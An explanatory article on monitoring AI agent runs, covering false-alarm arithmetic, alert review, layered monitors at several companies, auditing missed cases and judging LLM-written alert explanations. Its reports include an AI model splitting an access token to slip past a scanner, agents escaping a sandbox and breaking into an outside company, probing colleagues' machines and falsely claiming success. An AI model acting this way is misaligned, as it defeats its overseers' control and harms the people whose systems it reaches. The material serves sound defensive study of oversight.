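This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged run is a real case. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) used it to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare a condition is. Suppose a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

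Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector with perfect recall wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

Recall makes much less difference, as the same formula shows when written as a ratio:

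real alerts / false alerts = π/(1 − π) × *r*/*f*

Cutting the false positive rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 improves the ratio of true to false alerts a hundredfold, while raising recall from 0.7 to 1 improves it by only 43%. Axelsson doubted that any detector of his time could reach the lower false positive rate and still catch more than half of the attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to TraceAegis, which learns an agent's workflow from past runs. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 0.963, a precision of 0.967 and an accuracy of 0.965. At that recall, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal runs, and the precision implies about 10 false alarms (289/299 = 0.967). The accuracy fits if the test also contained 300 normal runs ((289 + 290)/600 = 0.965). The false positive rate was therefore about 10/300, or 3.3%. The table applies these rates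 to 100,000 runs with different shares of abnormal ones.

| Abnormal runs | Real cases flagged | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48,150 | 1,667 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,630 | 3,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 963 | 3,300 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 3,330 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3,333 | 0.3% |

The figures for rare anomalies are rough because they are based on ten false alarms. The actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 2 to 6%. If one run in 1,000 is abnormal, that would put precision between about 2 and 5%.

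For half of the alerts to be real at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1,000. A test with 300 normal runs can't establish a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* normal runs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 1% for 300 runs. Establishing a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm, more than twice the 1,300 that Liu and colleagues collected for each agent.

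*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* includes a similar conversion for a detector that combines several signals. The detector's precision was at least 0.97 on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. With a recall of 0.632 and a false positive rate of 10%, its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

### How many alerts can people review?

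Because of this, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to live performance. In practice, the number of alerts people have time to review determines the threshold.

That number also limits precision, which can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of runs flagged. Suppose 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 runs are real cases. If a clerk reviews the 100 runs with the highest scores, at most 10% of them can be real, however good the detector is. If the clerk reviews only 20, the limit rises to 50%, but a detector that isn't very good at ranking runs will miss more of the real cases than it would with 100.

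Advani tested this kind of ranking on the agents that falsely claimed success. When reviewers could look at 10% of the runs, the word-based classifier found 72% of the false successes, and half of its alerts were real. The strongest judge found 13%, hardly better than the 10% expected from choosing runs at random. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the test were false successes. If false successes were much rarer, most of the classifier's alerts would be false too.

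Some detectors can't work within a small review budget. If a detector gives its highest score to 20% of normal runs, any threshold that produces alerts will flag at least that 20%. The Mistral judge in the previous section, which gave 640 of 660 runs the same top score, would flag nearly every run.

Investigating an alert can also take a long time. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* covers a survey by Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring. Just over half of the respondents said that their organisations needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to investigate and fix it. This is elapsed time, and it covers all kinds of anomaly, not just those involving agents. The obstacles respondents named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

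Axelsson expected that frequent false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to check each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gives this some support. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Permission requests aren't quite the same as alerts, the testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, a clerk who has just cleared 50 harmless invoices may well look less carefully at the next one.

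### What Snowflake found

Few companies publish what happened to their alerts. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has done so in two undated posts about monitoring its own staff's use of AI agents. All the figures are the company's own.

One post is about a version called Dangerous Activity Detection, which looks for people who use agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 (3.4%) as real. They found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work, classed two as possible, and left 26 open for lack of context. If all 28 unresolved sessions were real, the share of real alerts would be 8%.

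The other Snowflake post describes a two-stage version called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. It covers both agents that exceed their task and people who misuse agents, and its scope includes cyberattacks, biological threats and breaches of company policy. In a trial on about 12,000 runs by a control group of engineers, it flagged three people. Reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like mapping a network. The company now uses this version on about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them.

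| | Flagged sessions | Control group | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Dangerous Activity Detection | Two-stage version | Two-stage version |
| Total examined | Not given | About 12,000 runs | About 18,000 runs a day |
| Flagged | 610 sessions | 3 people | Under 0.2%, so fewer than 36 runs a day |
| Confirmed | 21 sessions | 1 case | Not given |

The precision figures of 3.4% and 33% aren't comparable, so they don't show that precision rose. The first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of people, each of whom may have had hundreds of runs. The two versions also look for different things, and three flagged people are too few for a meaningful percentage. Snowflake warns that the 21 in 610 isn't a measure of accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers were conservative. The 21 in 610 also doesn't confirm the 2.8% calculated for TraceAegis.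 Nobody knows how common real cases were among Snowflake's sessions, so the two numbers are close by coincidence.

The daily flag rate limits the false positive rate to about 0.2%, because false alerts can't outnumber all alerts. That is far below the 3.3% for TraceAegis. But we can't infer recall from the flag rate. Precision could be at most 50% if one run in 1,000 were dangerous, and at most 5% if one in 10,000 were.

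The post about the 610 sessions also mentions 98.2% accuracy for a fast decision model, but it doesn't describe the test data, and accuracy means little when real cases are rare.

### Cheap checks first

A language model that reads every run closely is slow and expensive, so many companies use a cheap detector to decide which runs it should read. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is still in private preview, works this way. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

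1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all sessions for outliers.
2. A language model reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. A closer analysis examines single tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example from Google. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The model in the second layer analyses the whole exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. If the case needs closer examination, the third layer goes through the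 individual calls. The resulting alert is labelled "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and lists recommended measures such as limiting how often this user can call the tool.

An employee doing a stock count might produce the same calls, so the 95% needs evidence, but Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false alarm rates. The analysis also runs separately from the agent, which avoids slowing it down, but some of the catalogue may be gone before the alert arrives. Developers can have their application look up the findings and block later calls.

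Adding a stage removes false alerts, but it also loses real cases. If the first stage catches a share *r*₁ of real cases and the second catches a share *r*₂ of those it receives, then

overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

and overall recall can never be higher than *r*₁. For example, a statistical first pass would probably let through the run in which the invoice agent pays a firm with a similar name. A language model might have noticed that the vendor names didn't match, but it never reads the run.

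Anthropic has measured this trade-off in the auto mode that it compared with human testers. The mode has the same structure as a log detector, but its model checks actions before they run, instead of asking the user for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

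| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real excessive actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Precision if one action in 1,000 were dangerous (calculated from the first two rows) | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of real cases missed, to 17%. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. Anthropic can tolerate the remaining false alarms because each one usually leads only to a retry, in which the agent tries another way to do its job. If the filter blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

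The first stage should therefore lean heavily towards flagging, since a later stage can discard a false alarm but can't recover a missed case. The second stage also needs testing on runs the first has flagged. These include the strangest normal runs, so the second stage's false positive rate may be much higher on them than on ordinary runs.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* covers an OpenAI post of 29 October 2026 that describes four layers of monitoring. In the first, small classifiers read a model's internal activations. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips this layer and goes directly to the second, where a language model reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls. This takes more compute but avoids missing cases that the classifiers would fail to flag. If the language model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs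 what happened, and can write and run code to examine the evidence.

OpenAI had already changed its monitoring after trouble with an internal model that worked on its own for long periods. In one case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, which then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, which another company might well have called serious, an agent connected to other machines under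 its owner's account and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. The post gives no counts of sessions, alerts or false alarms, so readers cannot calculate precision or recall from it.

Better figures exist for detection speed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested its expanded system by replaying the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they had broken in during the original incident. In September, it flagged a live escape to the internet within 15 minutes. These are good results, but the designers already knew about the replayed incident, and neither case shows how many false alerts the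 team receives.

### Authorisation, role and task

Snowflake's reviewers found that most of the flagged activity was legitimate work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that resembled an attack. A better description of the tool calls wouldn't have helped much, because an intruder can make the same calls as a tester who has permission.

In a three-week trial of the two-stage version, Snowflake monitored about 6,000 sessions by people whose job was to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but it raised no alerts once it had taken the authorised scope of their work into account. That is the right result if they all stayed within that scope, but the post gives no figures on whether anyone went beyond it. A detector that ignored the whole team would also have raised no alerts.

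Suppose 100 of the invoice agent's 10,000 runs change a vendor's bank details, and five of those changes are frauds. If the detector flags every change, its precision is 5%. Now suppose the log also records approvals, and 90 of the 95 legitimate changes were approved but none of the frauds were. Flagging only unapproved changes gives ten alerts, five of which are real. But if a fraudster persuades a clerk to approve two of the frauds, the detector will miss them. Context such as approvals therefore needs to come from a source that the agent and the people it corresponds with can't easily change.

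A person's role is weaker evidence than approval of a specific action. An accounts clerk is more likely than a sales assistant to have a good reason for changing bank details, but that doesn't make every change by a clerk legitimate. The task can matter even more, since an agent might have permission to edit vendor records even though its user has only asked it to read an invoice.

A checking model can misjudge what a user has authorised even when it has the user's messages. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its checks had missed and found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the change's stored history. Anthropic tried to correct these errors with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

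### Counting the missed cases

False alerts are easier to count than missed cases, because somebody reviews the alerts, while missed cases are among thousands of runs that nobody has looked at. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

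One remedy is to review a random sample of the runs that the detector did not flag. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does this with 5% of the activity that passes its first layer. Suppose a first stage passes 95,000 runs, and reviewers check a random 5% of them, or 4,750. If they find two real cases, the best estimate is that the first stage missed 2/0.05 = 40. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 144. If they find none, the first stage could still have missed as many as 60.

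A company can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling risky runs more heavily. For the invoice agent, reviewers might check half of the unflagged runs that changed bank details and 1% of the others. To correct for the uneven sampling, they would count each real case found in the first group as two and each in the second as 100.

The estimate also depends on who reviews the sample. At OpenAI, a language model in the next layer of the system does this. If that model misses the same problems as the first layer, the audit won't find them and the system will look better than it is. At least part of the sample should therefore go to people who can check facts outside the log.

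In its control-group trial, Snowflake had three models read every run, including those the detector had passed. People then reviewed the runs on which the models disagreed. The post doesn't report how many missed cases this review found. The review would have missed any case that all three models wrongly labeled harmless, because the models agreed on those runs.

Planted cases are another way to measure misses, since the tester knows how many there are. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its experiment with paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. Real misbehaviour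 might be easier to catch than these attacks, or harder because it looks more like ordinary work.

For the invoice agent, the company will learn of some missed cases without an audit, because suppliers who haven't been paid tend to complain. A supplier who has been paid twice may stay quiet, so the company would still need to compare its payments with its orders.

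## How does a language model turn an alert into an explanation?

To act on an alert, a clerk needs to know what the agent did, why it looks odd and what to check first. An alert with only a run number and a score of 11.2 bits leaves all of this out. Ma and colleagues note that research on ordinary software has also shifted from detecting problems to explaining why they happened and what to do about them.

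Most explainers prepare an extract from the log, put it into a prompt with some background, ask the model for an answer in a set format, and check the result. Each step can lose information, and the reviewer may see only the final text.

### Preparing the log

Suppose the log of the suspicious invoice run has nine entries. A program might reduce them to this extract:

```
1  request              clerk 12: "Pay invoice 3391"
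3  read_invoice         3391 → vendor 2207, 4,180 euros, ACCOUNT_B
5  lookup_vendor        2207 → ACCOUNT_A
7  update_bank_details  2207, ACCOUNT_B → done
9  schedule_payment     2207, 4,180 euros, ACCOUNT_B → booked
```

The program left out the even-numbered entries, which are model calls, because they are long. One of them may have contained the agent's reason for changing the account, so the extract should state what is missing. Otherwise, the explainer may write that the agent gave no reason when the program had removed it. Keeping the original numbers also helps a reviewer find the entries in the full log.

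The program has replaced each bank account number with its own placeholder, since the explainer may run on another company's servers. If both numbers had become "REMOVED", the extract would no longer show that the new account differs from the old one. Even separate placeholders hide some information, such as the new account's country. And if the program restarts the placeholders at ACCOUNT_A in every run, nobody can tell from them that thirty runs paid into the same account.

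Shortening loses more information. Invoice 3391 might be two pages long, but the extract includes only three values from it. If the second page contains an instruction to update the bank details, the explainer's input omits the most likely cause of the change.

Longer runs have to be cut more heavily. *Transect* (2026), which describes a package for analysing long agent runs, limits the task text of a sub-agent (an agent that works on part of another agent's task) to 800 characters, or roughly 130 words, so a restriction stated after that point would be lost. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds tests from real agent sessions. In some long sessions, the agent's software had replaced the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. To describe these sessions, the system reads only the part before the first summary. That should be enough to identify the topic, but an explainer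 that did the same would miss any fault in the rest of the session.

Another option is to summarise the run instead of cutting it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this when Claude began to operate computers for its users. A model summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. A clerk who needs to answer a different question might need the exact account number, which such a summary could easily leave out.

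Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, rather than relying on the summaries to hide private information. This avoids the problems with placeholders but requires a trustworthy place to run the model.

### Writing and checking the explanation

The prompt also needs the user's request and the relevant policy, in this case the rules on order checks and bank changes. Without them, the explanation rests on a guess about what the company considers normal. Ma and colleagues point out that engineers rarely diagnose a fault from logs alone; they also consult past incidents, operating instructions and code. The explanation can't reflect anything missing from both the log and the prompt, such as an unwritten habit of confirming bank changes by phone.

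A fixed set of fields makes explanations easier to compare and check. For the invoice agent, the prompt could ask for:

- what happened;
- the numbers of the log entries that show it;
- the likely cause;
- how confident the explainer is;
- what the reviewer should do next.

A field for "the likely cause" encourages the model to name one cause even if several fit, so the prompt should allow it to list alternatives or answer "unknown". The model also writes the value in the confidence field, and "90%" does not mean that nine in ten such explanations are correct.

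A program can then check that the cited entries exist and that every amount, tool name and account in the explanation matches them. It can't check the stated cause this way. In Anthropic's system, a second summary describes a user's overall activity and cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the summary suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model may have chosen citations that fit its summary.

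Few prompts work well the first time. NIST, the US standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to a paper that describes development as a repeated cycle. Developers prepare the log data, design a scanner (a reusable check that runs over many logs), test it and revise it. The paper's examples use Inspect Scout, a free tool that Transect also builds on.

### Two explanations of one alert

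Both of these explanations could come from the extract above.

| Field | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent replaced vendor 2207's stored account with the one on invoice 3391, then scheduled a payment of 4,180 euros to it. It did not call `check_order`. | The agent made an unapproved change to vendor 2207's bank details, then scheduled a payment of 4,180 euros to the new account. It did not call `check_order`. |
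| Evidence | Entries 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Entries 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| Likely cause | The agent probably took the new account from the invoice. The log does not show whether anyone approved the change. | The agent bypassed the approval process. |
| Confidence | High for the actions, low for the cause | High |
| Next step | Hold the payment and call the vendor on the phone number that was on file before the change. | Cancel the payment and report an attempted fraud. |

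Explanation A uses only information from the log. Its one inference, that the account number came from the invoice, is well supported because ACCOUNT_B appears in entry 3, before the agent uses it in entry 7.

The cause, confidence and advice in Explanation B all depend on its one unsupported word, "unapproved". If a clerk had confirmed the new account by phone, anyone following the advice would leave a genuine bill unpaid and accuse a supplier of fraud. An automatic check of the evidence would not catch the mistake, because all four entries exist and the amount is right.

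Both explanations also mention the missing call to `check_order`. That claim is sound because the logger records every tool call, so if a call isn't in the log, the agent didn't make it. But the logger doesn't record approvals, so a missing approval entry doesn't show that approval wasn't given. The prompt should list the kinds of event the logger records, to help the explainer tell these cases apart. If the company later adds a reliable approvals field, an empty field would support the word "unapproved".

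### LumiMAS's explanation layer

LumiMAS, whose autoencoders appeared earlier, passes every alert to two further agents. One classifies the anomaly and the other looks for its origin.

The classifying agent receives the log and descriptions of six categories: benign, bias, hallucination, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning. Each description includes typical signs, such as invented references for hallucination. The agent has to choose exactly one category and record the evidence for and against each. It can overrule the detector by choosing benign.

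The second agent receives the log and the classification. If the classification is "benign", it should return 0 and explain why the run looks normal. Otherwise, it goes through the log in order, returns the number of the first agent responsible and explains how the fault spread. Its prompt includes instructions to consider agents that made the fault possible as well as the one that showed it, and not to choose agent 1 automatically, presumably because the model tended to do so. If a reading agent, a records agent and a payment agent shared the invoice work, the explanation might identify the reading agent as responsible for passing on a false account number.

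Solomon and colleagues tested how the benign option affected the combined detector's alerts. In the table, the misinformation attack adds false statements to the user's request, the exhaustion attack makes the agent produce output that its software can't read, and the backdoor attack changes the agent's behaviour when a hidden condition applies.

| Scenario | False positive rate, before | After | Recall, before | After |
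|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Bias | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Direct injection: misinformation | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Direct injection: exhaustion | 0.27 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Direct injection: backdoor | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Indirect injection | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.279 | 0.100 | 0.763 | 0.676 |

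(The starting values differ slightly from those given earlier, which were averages over five training runs.)

The paper reports that false positives fell by roughly 60% on average, though the means in its table fall by 64%. The classifier also dismissed about one in nine of the real cases that the detector had caught, and 17 out of 100 in the exhaustion attack, so the paper understates the loss of recall when it calls it slight. With 100 real cases among 10,000 invoice runs, these rates would reduce false alerts from about 2,760 to 990 and real ones from 76 to 68. Precision would rise from 2.7% to 6.4%, so most of the explanations would still be about harmless runs.

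In a separate test on 800 runs, the classifier labelled 95% of the normal runs as benign. It labelled a smaller share of the detector's false alerts as benign (only 6 of 37 in the bias application), probably because those are the strangest normal runs.

The classifier is less reliable at naming the type of failure. It identified 78% of bias cases but misclassified most cases of hallucination, indirect injection and memory poisoning, and it often labelled attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that a successful attack makes an agent's output stray from its input, as a hallucination does. Requiring the classifier to choose exactly one category probably makes this worse, because a run in which poisoned data leads an agent to state something false fits both categories.

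A wrong label can lead to the wrong response. If the language model attributed the invoice alert to a hallucinated account number, a clerk might correct the number and move on. If the model attributed it to an injection, the clerk would have reason to block the sender and look for other invoices from the same source. The second agent also starts its search from the label, so a wrong label may misdirect it.

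Generating explanations also increased the average time per decision over the seven scenarios from less than a tenth of a second to about ten seconds, using about 27,000 tokens. This is still practical because LumiMAS runs the two agents only on alerts.

The team also tried letting the classifier write its own labels, to describe kinds of failure missing from the list. Human reviewers found these labels relevant but inconsistent. For example, the classifier called one case of bias "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and a similar one "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly". Anyone counting labels would have mistaken these for different problems. The researchers suggest grouping similar labels afterwards, which other systems already do on a much larger scale.

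### Describing patterns across many runs

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out how people use its chatbot, without having staff read their conversations. It works in stages:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding.
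3. K-means clustering groups similar embeddings. It starts with *k* trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

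On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Clio also found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which was not visible in single conversations.

To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private details. These measures don't formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output. Dropping small groups also makes Clio less suitable for finding anomalies, because it would remove a failure that has happened only three times.

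K-means has a similar weakness, because it assigns every run to a group, however badly the run fits. TraceDance applied Clio's method to 10,000 sessions with Claude Code and 10,000 with OpenClaw. A small model wrote short phrases for each session's subject and type of task, k-means sorted the phrases into 20 groups, and GPT-5.6 Sol named the groups and checked that they made sense. This works well for an overview, but if a company sorted 20,000 invoice runs into 20 groups, the average group would contain 1,000 runs, and thirty frauds could easily go unnoticed in a group that size.

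*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research lab Transluce that helps developers examine agent runs for broken tasks, faults in the software around an agent, and unexpected behaviour. Since June 2026, users have been able to write an analysis as a short program. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query selects 100 runs, then GPT-5.4 mini reads each run separately and writes one or two sentences about any mistakes. Another query collects these summaries, and GPT-5.5 sorts them into five to ten categories. Docent shows the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, so a reader who doubts a category can go back to the summaries and then to the runs.

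In this example, the model that creates the categories receives only the summaries, so the first question determines what it can find. In the earlier example of thirty invoice runs that all pay into the same new account, no single run contains an obvious mistake, so the summaries would probably not mention the account. A database query on account numbers would find the pattern without a language model.

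Researchers have used Docent on agent runs in several ways:

- *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares phone agents that type commands with agents that use the screen. Docent grouped summaries of their failed runs into 20 and 18 clusters respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 then assigned each cluster to one of nine types of failure, using the cluster's name and eight randomly chosen summaries.
- *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses fixed questions instead of open-ended grouping. GPT-5 checked 1,634 runs for behaviour such as an agent verifying its own work, and the researchers compared the success rates of runs with and without it.
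- Transluce investigated why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page blames time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's.

In the phone study, a lot of detail can be lost between a run and its final label. A whole run becomes a summary, the summary joins a cluster, and a model labels the cluster after reading eight examples. If one summary in ten belonged to a different type of failure, a random sample of eight would miss all of them 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Docent left 4.1% of the command agents' failures and 2.4% of the screen agents' failures out of the clusters as noise, and the study excluded these from its counts for each cluster. These excluded runs might be the most interesting ones for anyone looking for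 rare anomalies.

The leaderboard's comparison is limited in a different way because it doesn't show whether a behavior caused success. If 60% of runs in which the agent verified its work succeed, compared with 40% of the others, verification may have helped, or agents may have more time to verify their work on easy tasks.

Time-outs are easier to trust as an explanation because a program can count them. But the share of runs that timed out rose by 20 points, while the score fell by only 6.5. Unless the newer model did better on the other runs, many of the extra time-outs must have occurred in runs that would have failed anyway.

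### Which inputs moved the score?

None of these written accounts is based on the detector's own calculation. LumiMAS's two agents, for example, receive the log but not the reconstruction error that caused the alert, so they may find a good reason for concern that had nothing to do with the detector's score.

Feature attribution instead divides a detector's score among its inputs. This is simple for the model that measures surprise because its score is a sum over steps, as shown in the earlier table for the suspicious run. For an autoencoder, an operator can list the features with the largest reconstruction errors.

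Other detectors need indirect methods. Perturbation methods change an input and measure how the score responds. Gradient methods calculate the derivative ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, which is how fast the score *F* changes as an input *x*ᵢ changes. Different methods can give different answers. Adding the missing order check between the bank change and the payment lowers the score from 11.2 to 9.6 bits. This drop of 1.6 bits is smaller than the 2.8 bits for the payment step, because an order check after a bank change is also slightly unlikely under the model.

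*AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) combines attribution with a written report. Its logs come from HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, so the results may not carry over to agents. The detector is RoBERTa, a small language model trained on 4,000 labelled samples. It made two mistakes on a test set of 500, an accuracy of 99.6%.

When a user asks why an entry is anomalous, the system examines RoBERTa's attention. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. The system scores token *j* by averaging the attention it receives:

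*s*ⱼ = (1/*LHT*) Σ *A*ᵢⱼ

where the sum covers all *L* layers, all *H* heads in each layer and all *T* tokens *i* in the entry, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. It lists the tokens with the highest scores and the heads that concentrate on the fewest tokens. It also gives a warning if a head spends too much attention on the markers at the start and end of the text, which carry no log content. GPT-4o turns the results into a readable answer.

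A report based on attention weights is more closely tied to the detector than a fresh reading of the log would be, but attention is a doubtful measure of influence. A high weight means that the detector passed on information from that token. It does not show whether the token affected the verdict, or whether it made the entry look more anomalous or more normal. The system also uses Captum, a library of gradient and perturbation methods that measure influence more directly. Users can see Captum's results in a separate tab, but the published procedure for the written report takes only attention weights as input. GPT-4o can also add unsupported claims when it rewrites the findings, as it could when explaining a log directly.

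Attribution helps an operator only if they can understand the feature it identifies. An operator can understand that a run scored high because it took ten times as long as usual. But LumiMAS's text detector works on embeddings, and it wouldn't help an operator to learn that the 212th number in one of them was unusual. The combined detector is even harder to interpret, because it measures its error on compressed versions of the features. Methods that highlight parts of the log also can't show missing events. They can mark the bank change and the payment, but not an order check that isn't in the log.

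For the invoice alert, the company could include each step's score in the explainer's prompt. The explainer could then write that three-quarters of the score came from a rare change of bank details and the rest from a payment that followed without an order check. The clerk would know why the detector raised the alert, but would still have to call the vendor to find out whether the new account is genuine.

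## How can one tell whether an explanation is true?

An explanation of an alert usually makes several claims that need different evidence. Suppose the explainer writes about the suspicious invoice run: "The detector flagged this run because the agent skipped the order check. The agent changed the vendor's bank details and paid into the new account because the invoice told it to." This contains claims about three things:

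- *why the detector fired*: the missing order check raised the score;
- *what the agent did*: it skipped the check, changed the bank details and scheduled a payment to the new account;
- *why the agent did it*: it followed an instruction in the invoice.

The log records every tool call, so one can use it to check what the agent did, but not why the detector fired, because it doesn't include the detector's calculation. An explainer that receives only the log and the alert has to guess why the detector fired. The agent's reasons are even harder to establish, since the log contains at best indirect evidence of what influenced the agent's model. Wang and colleagues similarly call for every claim in an analysis of agent logs to have evidence, a reference standard and a validation method that suit it.

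### Convincing or faithful

An explanation is convincing if readers find it plausible. It is faithful if it gives the reasons that in fact produced the alert.

In the previous section, adding the missing order check lowered the score only from 11.2 to 9.6 bits, so with the earlier threshold of 5.7 the alert would still have gone off. The claim about the order check is therefore wrong about the detector, though it is convincing because company policy requires the check.

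The clerk should hold the payment either way, so this mistake matters more to whoever maintains the detector. A run that skips the order check without changing any bank details scores 5.7 and raises no alert, but the explanation might lead the maintainer to conclude that the detector catches skipped checks and that no separate rule is needed.

Faithful explanations can also be unconvincing. If a software update renamed a field and the detector now flags every run, the faithful explanation is that the field has a new name. A clerk would find that a poor reason to hold a payment, but the maintainers would learn from it that they need to retrain the detector.

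### Remove the cited events, then keep only those

The first claim is testable by anyone who can run the detector on an altered log. Let *F*(*x*) be the score of run *x*, and let *E* be the events that the explanation cites as the reason for the alert. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *E*)

sufficiency = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*E* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the anomaly score falls when the cited events are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the cited events are kept. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

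The table shows both applied to the invoice alert, using the model that adds up the surprise of each step. When the test removes a call, the calls before and after it become adjacent, and the model scores the new step between them. All values are in bits.

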